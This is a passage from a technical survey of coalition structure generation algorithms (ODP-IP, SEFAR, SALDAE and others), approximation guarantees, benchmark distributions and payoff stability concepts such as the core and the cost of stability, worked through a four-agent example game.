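The first of these becomes very effective as groups grow. With 19 agents, the dynamic programme takes less than a second to find the best division of every coalition of up to nine members. Nine agents can be divided in 21,147 ways, so a branch that has placed nine agents is unlikely to have divided them in the best way, and IP can usually abandon it.

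ODP-IP is an anytime algorithm with a worst-case time of O(3^n). In Michalak and colleagues' tests with 25 agents, it was up to one or two orders of magnitude faster than either of the two algorithms it combines. It uses two processors where each of those uses one, which accounts for at most a factor of two. For several kinds of random coalition values, it divides 30 agents into coalitions in seconds.

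### Choosing the sizes by computer

The two halves of ODP-IP still duplicate some of each other's work. BOSS, which Narayan Changder, Samir Aknine and others published in 2021, also combines IDP with IP but searches from both directions to reduce the overlap.

More recent algorithms have changed the dynamic programme itself. IDP uses the same rule about sizes for every n. SMART, published in 2024 by a group that included Changder, Aknine and Sandholm, instead searches for a better selection of coalitions in an offline phase. It then combines dynamic programming over the selected coalitions with a search of the subspaces.

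Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, present an algorithm called SEFAR. It runs several dynamic programming processes in parallel, each of which splits coalitions of only a few sizes. For eight agents, it uses three processes, which split coalitions of sizes {2,7,8}, {5,8} and {2,4,8} respectively. For example, the {5,8} process can search the subspace of structures with sizes 2, 3 and 3 by splitting 8 into 3 and 5, then 5 into 2 and 3. Together, the processes cover every subspace.

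A preprocessing program chooses these sets once for each number of agents, by estimating how long each size takes and looking for the quickest set that reaches each subspace. During the search, SEFAR also discards subspaces by their upper bounds, as IP does. To measure the worst case, Taguelmimt and colleagues turned this last feature off:

| Agents | SEFAR, worst case | IDP | ODP |
|---|---|---|---|
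| 18 | 0.121 s | 0.520 s | 0.398 s |
| 20 | 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 22 | 7.9 s | 24.7 s | 19.8 s |

Parallel processing accounts for at least part of this gain. With eight agents, IDP evaluates 1,373 splits. SEFAR's three processes evaluate 659, 967 and 645, so even the longest finishes sooner than IDP would, but together they evaluate 2,271. On a single processor, SEFAR would be slower than IDP here unless it could discard enough subspaces.

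With the upper bounds enabled again, Taguelmimt and colleagues compared SEFAR with ODP-IP and BOSS on nine kinds of random values, for 15 to 22 agents. SEFAR was faster on some and about equal on others. ODP-IP was faster than SEFAR on Modified Normal values and nearly tied with it on Normal values. They did not test SEFAR against SMART, so their results don't establish which of the two newest algorithms is faster.

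### Fixing the guarantee beforehand

IP's guarantee depends on the values, and agents can't know in advance how soon it will reach 50%. Travis Service and Julie Adams took a different approach in 2011, in which the agents choose a guarantee of 1/r and the algorithm's worst-case time follows from r. As Rahwan and colleagues explain, it has three steps:

1. For every group of agents, find the most valuable single coalition inside it.
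2. Run the dynamic programme, but only for coalitions of up to n/r members.
3. Choose the coalition C for which f(C) plus the most valuable single coalition among the other agents is highest. Divide C in the best way, form that coalition, and put any remaining agents in a coalition of their own.

To see why this gives at least 1/r of the optimum, take the best structure and divide its coalitions into r groups with totals as equal as possible. Let G be the group with the highest total, which is at least 1/r of the optimum, and let D be the most valuable coalition in G. Any other group's total plus v(D) is at least the total of G, because otherwise moving D into that group would make the totals more equal.

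At least one group has at most n/r agents. If that group isn't G, the dynamic programme has found the best way to divide its members, and D can still be formed from the other agents, so step 3 finds a value of at least that group's total plus v(D). If the group is G, dividing its members already gives enough.

In the four-agent game with r = 2, the dynamic programme stops after processing the pairs. Step 3 chooses {1,2}, whose members earn a total of 70 working separately, and adds the 80 that {3,4} earns. The total of 150 is optimal here, although the algorithm guarantees only half the optimum.

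The amount of computation falls quickly as r grows. For 30 agents, a guarantee of 1/2 takes about 4.5 × 10^12 splits, 13% of what ODP needs for the exact answer. A guarantee of 1/3 takes only 2 × 10^10 splits, so step 1 becomes the larger part of the work, at roughly 3 × 10^10 operations. Lowering the guarantee to 1/4 or less therefore saves very little more.

Service and Adams also built the idea into a full version of IDP that can stop early with a guarantee or continue to the optimum. When Rahwan and colleagues tested it in 2012, it needed four times as much memory as their hybrid and was much slower on all six kinds of coalition values. Its advantage is that it reaches its guarantees on a predictable schedule, whatever the coalition values are.

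### What the speed tests measure

Dynamic programmes take the same time whatever the values are, but the speed of IP and the hybrids depends on them. Nearly all published comparisons draw the values at random. The 2012 paper used these distributions, several of which later papers adopted:

| Name | Value of a coalition with s members |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere from 0 to s |
| Normal | Close to 10s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
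| Modified Uniform | Anywhere from 0 to 10s, plus a bonus of up to 50 for one coalition in five |
| Modified Normal | As Normal, plus a bonus of up to 50 for one coalition in five |
| NDCS | Normal, with mean s and variance s |
| Agent-based | The sum of its members' contributions, each drawn anew for every coalition around that agent's average strength |

Rahwan and colleagues proved that the distributions used before their work were biased. Under Uniform, for example, every structure of 20 agents has an expected total of 10, but the standard deviation is 5.8 for the grand coalition and only 1.3 for 20 single agents. Unusually high totals are therefore far more likely for some structures than for others, which gives an advantage to a search that tries those structures first. To remove this bias, they introduced NDCS, in which the mean and variance of a coalition's value both equal its size.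 Variances of independent values add, so with n agents every structure's total has mean n and variance n.

Real coalition values may be quite different from those used in these tests. In most of these distributions, adding one member to a coalition produces a new random value. But if a twelfth carrier joins eleven others, most of the routes stay the same, so the values of the two coalitions should be close. Agent-based values are a little more realistic because a strong agent tends to raise the value of every coalition it joins. None of the distributions comes from an actual planning problem, and it is hard to say whether real values would make the hybrids faster or slower.

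Differences in hardware also make the published times hard to compare. ODP-IP runs on two processors, and SEFAR runs on as many as its preprocessing requires. Taguelmimt and colleagues used a server with 256 GB of memory, while the 2012 tests ran on a desktop with 12 GB.

Memory limits all of these methods. For 35 agents, the list of values alone takes 275 gigabytes, more than that server holds, and the dynamic programmes add their own tables. Rahwan and colleagues thought ODP-IP was unlikely to solve problems of 40 agents or more.

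The times also exclude the time needed to calculate the coalition values. If each of the billion or so coalitions that 30 agents can form needs a routing plan that takes a millisecond to compute, calculating the values takes 12 days on one processor. Whether the search then takes five seconds or fifty makes little difference.

### Which method to use

For up to about 20 agents, ODP is the simplest choice. It takes a couple of seconds whatever the coalition values are, so the agents don't need to stop it early.

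From there to about 30 agents, a hybrid is usually better. ODP-IP has been tested the longest, and its code is freely available. It often finishes in seconds and has a usable answer almost from the start, and its worst-case running time grows no faster than that of dynamic programming. SMART and SEFAR are worth trying on a machine with several processors, preferably on a sample of the agents' own values, because the algorithms' ranking changes with the distribution of values.

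Service and Adams's method suits agents that have a fixed deadline and need a guarantee that holds whatever the coalition values are. Agents that can observe only the total value of each coalition structure must use the search orders of Sandholm and colleagues or their successors, whose guarantees rarely exceed one half of the optimal value. None of these methods can run when there are too many agents to list the coalition values, unless the agents restrict which coalitions may form or the values have a structure that a search can use.

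## Choosing coalitions for large groups

Forty agents can form about 1.1 trillion coalitions, and storing their values would take 8.8 terabytes. With 100 agents, the number of coalitions rises to about 10^30. Exact methods for arbitrary values cannot work at this scale, so methods for large groups have to limit which coalitions may form, rely on values that follow a pattern, or return a coalition structure with no guarantee of how good it is.

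### Limiting the size of coalitions

Sometimes the problem itself limits the size of coalitions, as when agents share a car with five seats. If coalitions may have at most k members, the number of possible coalitions among n agents grows roughly as n^k instead of 2^n. A hundred agents can form 166,750 coalitions of up to three members and about 79 million of up to five.

With k = 2, finding the best structure is a maximum-weight matching problem, which can be solved in about n³ steps. Each pair's weight is what its members gain by joining, and the goal is to choose non-overlapping pairs with the highest total weight. In the four-agent game, agents 3 and 4 gain 10 together, agent 1 gains 5 with either of them, and every other pair loses. The best matching pairs only agents 3 and 4, which raises the total value from 140 to 150, the true optimum.

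The problem becomes NP-hard when coalitions can have up to three members (k = 3), even if a coalition's value is the number of friendships among its members. Each agent can have at most two friends in its coalition, so n agents can have at most n friendships within coalitions. They reach n only if every agent is in a trio of mutual friends, and deciding whether a network can be divided into such trios is NP-complete.

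*Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* combines a size limit with a greedy choice. Once the agents have shared out the value calculations, they proceed as follows:

1. Each agent looks for the best coalition on its own list and announces it.
2. The agents compare the announcements and form the best coalition among them.
3. Its members withdraw, and the others delete every coalition that includes any of them.
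4. The remaining agents return to step 1 until nobody is left.

There are at most n rounds, so 100 agents with k = 3 look up at most about 17 million values.

The result depends on what "best" means, but in the four-agent game with k = 2, neither of the following rules leads to a total of 150. Choosing the highest value leads first to {1,4} or {3,4}, both worth 80. The other two agents then also form a pair, for a total of 135 or 130. Choosing the highest value per member leads first to {4}, then to {2}, and ends with a total of 145 or 140, depending on how the agents break a tie.

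If no coalition has a negative value, either rule guarantees at least 1/k of the best total possible under the size limit. Suppose the agents form C by the highest-value rule. Each coalition in the best structure that C newly blocks shares a member with C, so there are at most k of them, and none is worth more than C. Every coalition in the best structure is eventually formed or blocked, so the best total is at most k times the greedy total. Under the per-member rule, a blocked coalition may be worth up to k/|C| times as much as C, where |C| is the number of members of C. But C blocks at most |C| coalitions in the best structure, so together they are worth at most k times as much as C, and the same guarantee follows.

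The greedy total can come close to this limit. If {1,2} is worth 1.01, {1,3} and {2,4} are worth 1 each, and all other coalitions are worth nothing, the greedy method gets 1.01 out of a possible 2. The guarantee also does not account for what larger coalitions could have earned.

Matching agents in pairs also gives a guarantee when values come from a weighted graph with no negative weights and coalitions have at most k members. The six pairs in a coalition of four form three separate pairings: {1,2} with {3,4}, {1,3} with {2,4}, and {1,4} with {2,3}. The best of these has at least a third of the coalition's value. A coalition of five needs five pairings, each leaving one member out, so the best has at least a fifth. In general, the best matching of the whole group is worth at least 1/(k − 1) of the optimum for even k and 1/k for odd k. *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (2023)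 guarantees 1/(k − 1) for every k when all links have equal weight. Its algorithm gives agents an average of at least one friend each in their coalitions, not counting agents who must be alone in any structure, and no agent can have more than k − 1.

### Limiting who may work with whom

Talal Rahwan and others proposed a framework in which a coalition may form only if it has a permitted size, contains at least one group from a list of desirable groups, and contains none from a list of prohibited groups. Suppose that in the four-agent game every coalition must include agent 1 or agent 4, and agents 2 and 3 refuse to work together. That leaves nine coalitions and only two structures: {1,2} with {3,4}, and {1,3} with {2,4}. Both are worth 130, which is 20 less than the group could achieve without the constraints.

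The algorithm picks an agent and considers the coalitions with and without it separately. Suppose agents 2 and 3 can't be in the same coalition. Among coalitions that include agent 2, this constraint becomes a ban on agent 3, and among those without agent 2, it can be dropped. The constraints get simpler with each agent picked, until the permitted coalitions are easy to list. The algorithm solved random problems with 30 agents and 1,000 constraints in seconds, but it is unlikely to handle hundreds of agents.

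Suguru Ueda and colleagues instead allowed at most q coalitions with more than one member. With n agents, the best structure has at most n/2 such coalitions. Keeping the q most valuable of these and having everyone else work alone retains at least 2q/n of the best total, provided no value is negative. For 100 agents and q = 10, this guarantees 20%. In their model, each agent chooses an action and a team at the same time, and a solver maximises the total reward, so nobody has to calculate coalition values beforehand. The combined problem is still NP-hard.

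**Networks.** Roger Myerson introduced games in which a coalition can form only if its members are connected, directly or through one another, in a given network. The effect depends on the network's shape. If n agents stand in a line, the only permitted coalitions are unbroken stretches of it, and there are n(n + 1)/2 of them, or 500,500 for 1,000 agents. Let best(j) be the highest total for the first j agents, with best(0) = 0. The last stretch must start somewhere, so

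best(j) = max [best(i) + v({i+1, …, j})], over all i from 0 to j − 1.

For the four-agent game with the agents in numerical order, this gives 30, 70, 95 and finally 150, by adding {3,4} to best(2).

A star-shaped network, in which one agent is linked to all the others, has no more links than a line. But any group that includes the central agent is connected, so 30 agents have more than half a billion permitted coalitions. A sparse network is therefore not enough to keep the search manageable if coalition values can be arbitrary.

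Thomas Voice and colleagues added the condition that two agents without a direct link never affect what the other contributes to a coalition's value. On a tree (a network without loops), every coalition's value is then a sum of one number for each member and one for each link between members. Cutting the links with negative numbers and keeping the rest gives the best coalition structure.

Loops in the network make choosing coalitions harder. Suppose three agents are all linked, with weights 5, 5 and −8. The two agents joined by the negative link can't be separated without also cutting one of the positive links, because both are linked to the third agent. Separating them leaves a total of 5, compared with 2 if all three stay together. Voice and colleagues showed that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of agents if the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from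 being a tree, stays below a fixed limit. For networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links, the problem is NP-hard even when coalition values are sums of link weights.

Filippo Bistaffa and colleagues developed an exact search for games whose value has two parts, one that mergers never reduce and one that they never increase. For carriers, these could be fuel savings and coordination costs. The search starts with everyone alone and merges linked coalitions. At each step, it subtracts the current coordination costs from the savings that all the mergers still allowed would bring. If the result is no better than the best total found so far, it abandons the branch. The search solved problems with 60 agents in seconds.

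### Using patterns in the values

The compact formats for recording values do not all make structure generation easier:

| Format | Difficulty in general | An easy case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent types | Polynomial for a fixed number of types | – |
| Weighted graph | NP-hard | No negative weights, or a network close to a tree |
| Synergy coalition groups | NP-hard | No listed coalition has more than two members |
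| Marginal contribution net | NP-hard | No negative numbers and no "not" in the rules |
| Skill game | NP-hard | Few tasks, and a sparse pattern of shared skills |

**Agent types.** When agents of the same type are interchangeable, a search only needs to know how many of each type are left. Let s be the list of these counts and f(s) the best total for such a group. Then f is 0 for the empty group, and otherwise

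f(s) = max [v(x) + f(s − x)], over all non-empty coalitions x available from s.

Suppose there are two drivers and one trailer. One driver alone earns 2, two drivers together earn 3, and the trailer alone earns nothing. One driver with the trailer earns 7, and all three together earn 8. A group can have zero, one or two drivers and zero or one trailer, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 possible lists of counts. Without the trailer, the two drivers do best working separately, for a total of 4. For the whole group, the best choice is to pair one driver with the trailer and leave the other driver alone, for a total of 9.

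For 30 agents, ten of each of three types, there are 1,331 lists of counts, and the method makes about 286,000 comparisons. ODP needs 3.4 × 10^13 comparisons for 30 agents that are all different. For n agents of t types, the number of comparisons grows no faster than n^(2t), which is polynomial for fixed t but increases quickly with t. A hundred agents in five equal types need about 6.6 × 10^11 comparisons, which take 11 minutes at a billion a second. If every agent has its own type, the number of comparisons is again about 3^n.

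**Weighted graphs.** If all weights are positive, the grand coalition is best, and if all are negative, everyone should work alone. Finding the best coalition structure is hard when the weights are mixed. Yoram Bachrach and colleagues proved this using the independent-set problem, which asks whether a network has k members with no links among them. They give every link a weight of −k and add a new agent joined to all the others with weight 1. Each companion of the new agent adds 1 to their coalition's value, but each link between two companions subtracts k. A total of k is possible exactly when k members have no links among them, so a fast method for finding the best coalition structure would also solve the independent-set problem quickly.

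With **synergy coalition groups**, an optimal structure needs only listed coalitions, so the agents must choose non-overlapping ones from the list, which is the set-packing problem again. An auctioneer who sells items in bundles faces the same problem, and auction software works well on it in practice. Naoki Ohta and colleagues solved problems with around 100 agents and a few hundred listed coalitions in milliseconds.

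Choosing coalitions is at least as hard with **marginal contribution nets** as with weighted graphs, since each weighted link can be written as a rule with two agents. Ohta and colleagues search for the most valuable set of rules that can all apply in one coalition structure. Checking the rules in pairs is not enough. One rule might require agents 1 and 2 to be together, another agents 2 and 3, and a third agents 3 and 4 without agent 1. Any two of these can apply at once, but the first two put agents 1 and 3 in the same coalition, so the third cannot apply.

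Negative rules need extra constraints, because a solver maximizing the total would otherwise leave them out. Xiaojuan Liao and colleagues translated the whole problem into logic and used a general-purpose solver, which solved problems with 150 agents and 150 rules in a few seconds.

In a skill game where every agent has a unique skill and a coalition earns 1 if it can do any task at all, finding the best structure is also a set packing problem, because it means forming as many non-overlapping teams as possible that can each do a task. Bachrach and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for games with a fixed number of tasks and low treewidth in the network that links all agents sharing a skill. The method tries each way of assigning tasks to coalitions, then checks whether the agents can be arranged to supply the skills. The treewidth condition is rather demanding, because only a few agents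 may have any given skill. A haulage company would probably not meet it, since many of its agents can drive.

### Searching without a guarantee

When neither limits nor patterns help enough, agents can start from some structure and try to improve it. This search needs only the values of the coalitions it visits, so it can handle thousands of agents, but it may stop at a structure that isn't optimal. In the four-agent game, the structure {2}, {3}, {1,4} is worth 145, and no single split or merger raises the total. Reaching the optimum of 150 takes two steps. Agents 1 and 4 separate, which lowers the total to 140, and then agents 3 and 4 join.

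Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that lowers the total value. It picks a random neighbouring coalition structure and always moves there if the total is higher. If the total is lower by d, it moves with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that gradually falls. At T = 10 it accepts a loss of 5 about 61% of the time, and at T = 1 less than 1% of the time. The search therefore explores widely at first and accepts fewer losses later.

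Greedy randomised search builds a structure by placing one agent at a time, choosing at random among the best few options. It then tries to improve the structure by splitting or merging coalitions and by moving or swapping agents, and repeats the process many times. C-Link, a simpler method, starts with each agent alone and keeps making the most profitable merger until no merger is profitable, which takes about n³ steps. It finds a structure worth 150 in the four-agent game, but it cannot undo a merger, and it misses a valuable trio if no two of its members gain by pairing up.

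Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, present SALDAE, which keeps many structures in memory instead of one:

1. It takes the most valuable structure it has not yet explored and generates promising neighbours by splitting or merging coalitions.
2. It puts neighbours worth at least 99.5% of the best total found in a main list, and the rest in a reserve list.
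3. When it finds a new best structure, it builds a path to it from the previous best and evaluates every structure on the way. The path splits the old structure into single agents, then merges them into the new one.
4. If the main list runs out, it continues from the structures found on these paths, or from the reserve list.

Several searches run in parallel from different starting points. If two reach the same structure, the one that would explore it sooner keeps it.

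In tests with 4 to 20 agents, the exact algorithm ODP-IP computed the optimum for comparison. SALDAE found the optimum in 65.86% of runs on average, compared with 17.36% for PICS and 6.48% for CSG-UCT, two earlier methods for large groups. SALDAE's success rate ranged from 26% on Normal values to 100% on Pascal values. On several distributions, including Normal, its structures were worth over 99% of the optimum even when it didn't find the best one. SALDAE used ten processor cores, while PICS used twenty and CSG-UCT used one, but SALDAE also did better than both in tests with a single search.

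SALDAE stopped when ODP-IP found the optimum, so these tests give no reason to prefer it for 20 agents. SALDAE is meant for hundreds or thousands of agents. The optimum is unknown for games that large, so Taguelmimt and colleagues scored each method against the best result among the methods tested. SALDAE scored highest on most kinds of values and about the same as PICS on Beta and Uniform values. But the best method tested gets the top score even if every method is far from the optimum. Games with a few agent types would make a better test, because their exact optimum is available for 100 agents or more.

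### Polynomial time under random models

Two recent papers prove that fast methods usually succeed when the values come from a particular random process. Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, assumes that a few non-overlapping groups, called templates, are the only real source of value. Template T_j has a positive weight w_j, and

v(S) = the sum of w_j over all templates contained in S, plus random noise ξ(S).

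The noise has mean zero, is independent across coalitions, and rarely exceeds a few times its scale σ. The smallest gap between different weights must exceed 4σ√log(2n). The algorithm also receives a list of candidate coalitions that includes all the templates, and it repeatedly picks the most valuable candidate. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, it finds all k templates within k steps and loses at most 2kσ√log(2n) compared with the optimum.

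This is consistent with NP-hardness, which only means that no fast method solves every case unless P = NP. The valuable coalitions here are already on the list and never overlap, whereas in hard cases of set packing they do overlap, so choosing one blocks several others.

The model needs no search. The grand coalition contains every template, so its value is the sum of all the weights plus a single noise term, and no structure can gain more from the templates. Majumdar also argues that dynamic programming and integer programming need exponential time to find a structure of similar quality, but either could match the greedy method by checking the grand coalition first.

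The proof also has gaps. It requires every weight to be large compared with the noise, but the stated condition only concerns the differences between weights. It also assumes that the noise stays below 2σ√log(2n) for an exponential number of coalitions at once. With 30 agents and normally distributed noise, more than 50,000 of the billion coalitions would exceed that limit. The true optimum may get part of its value from coalitions with unusually high noise, so the proof does not establish the stated loss.

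*Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (Majumdar, 2026) studies a more realistic problem, in which a planner sees only total payoffs. In each episode, some of m candidate coalitions are active, and the payoff is the sum of their contributions plus noise. Only K of the candidates contribute anything. In each of K steps, the algorithm picks the candidate whose activity best matches the unexplained part of the payoffs, then re-estimates the contributions of all candidates picked so far. An exact solver then finds the best structure using only the K coalitions picked.

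The recovery theorem requires that:

- the list includes every profitable coalition;
- each real contribution is large enough to stand out from the noise;
- the activity patterns of any two candidates have a correlation below 1/(2K − 1).

The last condition is strict. With K = 10, two coalitions that are each active in 100 episodes may be active together in at most five. Coalitions violate this condition if they usually form at the same time, as the parts of a good structure would.

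Majumdar gives the number of episodes needed as proportional to K log m, which is about 92 for K = 10 and m = 10,000, before an unspecified constant. The paper's argument seems to support only K² log m, or about 920, because it requires every measured correlation to be accurate to within about 1/K, and the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes.

The last step does not run in polynomial time in general, even with perfect recovery. The K coalitions may overlap, so choosing among them is a set packing problem. A computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations when K = 20, but not all 2^200 when K = 200. The method removes irrelevant coalitions, but the solver must still make the hard choice among the relevant ones.

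### Fire crews and deadlines

*Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints* (Capezzuto, Tarapore and Ramchurn, 2021) uses public records of the London Fire Brigade to simulate sending crews to incidents. A few agents face many tasks, each with a place, a deadline and an amount of work. Crews form a coalition for one incident, disband, and regroup for the next. The aim is therefore to complete as many tasks as possible over time, rather than to find one best division of the agents.

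The simulations had up to 150 agents and 3,000 tasks. The new algorithm, D-CTS, runs on the agents without a central planner. It completed 3.79% more tasks than DSA-SDP, a leading distributed method, although the margins given around this figure are wide (42.22% and 1.96%). It also needed about a tenth as much communication and computation. For fire crews, these savings may matter more than the extra tasks completed, since a late plan is of little use. Capezzuto and colleagues measured completed tasks, not money, and they compared D-CTS with one rival method, so the results don't show how many more tasks a perfect plan would have completed.

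## Dividing payoffs so that no group gains by leaving

Self-interested agents won't stay in the best coalition structure unless their shares are large enough. In the four-agent game, the best structure is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, with a total of 150. If agents 3 and 4 split their 80 equally, agent 4 gets 40 but could earn 45 alone. Even if agent 4 gets 46, it still has a reason to leave, because it and agent 1 receive 76 between them and could earn 80 as a coalition.

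### The core

Write x(C) for the total payoff of the members of coalition C. If x(C) < v(C), the members can leave, form C and divide v(C) so that each of them gets more than before. The core is the set of outcomes in which no coalition can do this:

x(C) ≥ v(C) for every coalition C.

The original definition assumes that the grand coalition forms. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze extended it to other coalition structures in 1974. Airiau's *Lecture notes on Coalitional Games* explains that in their setting, agents can transfer money only within their own coalition, so each coalition in the structure shares exactly its own value. Agents can still object that they could earn more with outsiders, so the condition above applies to every possible coalition, including those that combine agents from different coalitions in the structure.

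In the four-agent game, agents 1 and 2 work alone and get 30 and 40, while agents 3 and 4 share 80. Agents 1 and 4 could earn 80 together, so agent 4 must get at least 50. Agents 1 and 3 could earn 60 together, so agent 3 must get at least 30. These two minimums add up to exactly 80, so the only possible division is (30, 40, 30, 50). No other coalition could gain by leaving either, although {1,2,4} gets only the 120 that it could earn by itself. Agent 1 gets no more than it earns alone, but what it could earn with agent 3 or agent 4 determines how those two split their 80.

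### Only the best structure can be stable

Let CS be a structure with payoffs x in the core, and let CS′ be any other structure. Both structures contain every agent exactly once, so the payoffs have the same sum whichever structure we use to group them. Therefore

V(CS) = Σ x(C) ≥ Σ v(C) = V(CS′), with both sums taken over the coalitions C in CS′.

The first equality holds because the coalitions in CS share exactly what they earn, and the inequality is the core condition. So no other structure can have a higher total. If CS′ has the same total, every coalition in it must receive exactly its value, so the same payoffs are also stable under CS′. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014) extends the result to agents who can belong to several coalitions.

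An approximate search can therefore return a nearly optimal structure whose value has no stable division. For example, the structure {3}, {1,2,4} is worth 145, or 97% of the optimum. Agent 3 gets 25. Agents 1 and 2 need at least 30 and 40 of the 120 that their coalition earns, so agent 4 gets at most 50. Agents 3 and 4 then have at most 75 between them, but could earn 80 by forming their own coalition.

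### When no division is stable

If the value of {1,4} rises from 80 to 84, the best structure stays the same, because any structure containing {1,4} is worth at most 84 + 40 + 25 = 149. But agent 4 now needs at least 54 and agent 3 still needs at least 30, and they have only 80 to share. By the theorem, no other structure can be stable either, so the core is empty.

The core can be empty even in a superadditive game. Elkind and colleagues give the example of three agents who earn 1 if at least two of them work together. However they divide the 1, one agent gets at least 1/3, so the other two get at most 2/3 between them and would gain by leaving to earn 1 together.

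Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a general test in the 1960s. Give each coalition C a weight λ(C) of zero or more so that, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. Such weights are "balanced", and we can think of λ(C) as the share of their time that the members of C spend working together. The core is non-empty exactly when

Σ λ(C) · v(C) ≤ the total value of the best structure, for all balanced weights.

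One direction is easy to prove. If x is in the core, each v(C) is at most x(C), so the weighted sum is at most Σ λ(C) · x(C), which equals the total payoff because each agent's payoff appears in it with a total weight of 1. The other direction follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

In the changed game, suppose agents 1, 3 and 4 each spend half their time with each of the other two, while agent 2 works alone. The weighted sum is ½(60 + 84 + 80) + 40 = 152, which exceeds 150, so the core is empty. In the original game the same sum is exactly 150, which explains why there was so little choice in how to divide the payoffs.

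There are infinitely many balanced weights, but *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024) describes a sharper version of the theorem that requires checking only the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. For three agents, these are the five coalition structures and the set of all three pairs with weight ½ each. The core of a superadditive three-agent game is therefore non-empty if half the sum of the pairs' values is at most the value of the grand coalition. The three delivery carriers meet this condition, since ½(0.76 + 0.24 + 0.01) = 0.505, which is less than the 0.88 they save together.

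### Convex games

Some games always have a non-empty core. A game is convex if

v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D) for all coalitions C and D.

In some games, an agent always adds at least as much value to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. The agents in such a game can reach a stable division by joining the grand coalition one by one, in any order, with each agent paid the value it adds on arrival. These payments add up to the value of the grand coalition.

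To see why these payoffs are stable, suppose only the members of a coalition C arrive, in the same order. The values they add sum to v(C). When all the agents arrive, each member of C joins a group that contains the one it joined before, so by convexity it adds at least as much. The members of C therefore receive at least v(C).

For example, suppose a coalition earns the square of its size. If three agents join one at a time and each receives what it adds, their payoffs are 1, 3 and 5. The first two together receive 4, which is what they could earn as a pair, and the other pairs receive more. Every joining order gives a stable division, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

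Many practical games aren't convex. *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes three players who can pool their budgets to buy one item that none can afford alone. The second player to join adds the item's whole value, and the third adds nothing.

### Tolerating a small shortfall

If the core is empty, the agents may still accept a division that no coalition can improve on by much. The ε-core requires only that x(C) ≥ v(C) − ε for every coalition C, and the least core is the ε-core with the smallest ε that leaves it non-empty. In the changed game, with each coalition still dividing its own value, agent 4 needs at least 54 − ε and agent 3 at least 30 − ε. They share 80, so ε must be at least 2. Setting ε = 2 gives (30, 40, 28, 52), where {1,3} and {1,4} each receive 2 less than they could earn. If a coalition would lose at least 2 by leaving,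 for example through time spent negotiating, no coalition gains by leaving.

Another version, the weak ε-core, allows a shortfall of ε per member, so a pair may fall short by up to 2ε. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues (2016), in *A Synergy Coalition Group based Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Formation*, combine it with payments between coalitions. In the changed game, the smallest ε is then 0.5, with payoffs of (31.5, 39.5, 27.5, 51.5). Agent 1 gets 1.5 more than it earns, and this comes from the other agents. Riley and colleagues argue that such payments are fairer to agents who must work alone for the good of the group when they could have earned more in other coalitions.

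Riley and colleagues also proved that a computer can find this division by checking only the coalitions that the synergy coalition group format stores, here seven of the fifteen. These are the single agents and the groups worth more together than under any split. If any other coalition receives too little, so does at least one part of its best split. The proof depends on setting the allowed shortfall per member, so that larger coalitions may be short by more. If every coalition could be short by the same total amount, two separate pairs could each be within the limit while their union exceeded it.

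The paper's algorithm finds the best structure and these coalitions in a single run. It is a version of DP, the dynamic programme that considers every split of every coalition. For 18 agents with normally distributed coalition values, it looked up about 60% as many values as DP. ODP needs about a third of DP's work, but it doesn't find the payoffs.

### Paying agents to stay

An outside party, such as a regulator or platform owner, may be willing to pay to keep the coalitions together. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest subsidy that makes some division stable, given that the agents receive it only if they stay in their coalitions.

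In the changed game this cost is 2. The three pairs of agents 1, 3 and 4 need 60, 84 and 80. These add up to 224, which counts each agent twice, so the three agents need at least 112 in total. With agent 2's 40, this makes 152, and the payoffs (32, 40, 28, 52) meet every condition. The whole subsidy goes to agent 1, although agents 3 and 4 are the ones sharing the 80, because each unit paid to agent 1 makes it less willing to join either of them. If the subsidy went only to agents 3 and 4, it would have to be 4.

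The agents need 152 in total whichever structure they form, so the structure with the highest total value needs the smallest subsidy to be stable. The subsidy is 7 for the structure made up of {1} and {2,3,4}, and 12 for the grand coalition.

The subsidy of 2 equals the weak ε of 0.5 multiplied by the number of agents. If we take 0.5 from each of the four subsidised payoffs, the total falls from 152 to 150 and each coalition is short by 0.5 per member. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) lists finding the weak ε as one of several equivalent problems. In another, every coalition accepts the same percentage less than its value, which here is 2/152, or about 1.3%.

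The subsidy can be larger than the value of the grand coalition. Suppose seven agents form seven teams of three, arranged so that each agent is in three teams and any two teams share exactly one agent. A coalition earns 1 if it contains a whole team, and 0 otherwise. Two coalitions with no agents in common can't both earn 1, so the game is superadditive and the grand coalition is optimal. But each team needs a total payoff of at least 1 to stay, and adding up the payoffs of the seven teams counts every agent three times, so the agents need 7/3 in total. The grand coalition earns 1, so the subsidy is 4/3. Bachrach and colleagues proved that in a superadditive game with n agents the subsidy is at most (√n − 1) times the value of the grand coalition, and larger versions of this example come close to that limit. If a coalition's value depends only on its size, their proof implies that the subsidy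 is at most the grand coalition's value.

### Stability inside each coalition

Lee and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that no group within a single coalition should gain by breaking away from it. In both versions of the four-agent game, agents 3 and 4 then need only 25 and 45, so agent 3 can get anything from 25 to 35. A structure in which every agent is alone always meets this requirement, because its coalitions contain no smaller groups.

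A structure can be stable in this weaker sense without earning the highest total. In one of the paper's test games, eight players pool their budgets to choose from 50 items. The grand coalition earns the highest possible total, 5,609, but however that is divided, some group would gain by leaving. The best structure that is stable in the weaker sense has two coalitions and earns 5,606, about 0.05% less.

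### The nucleolus

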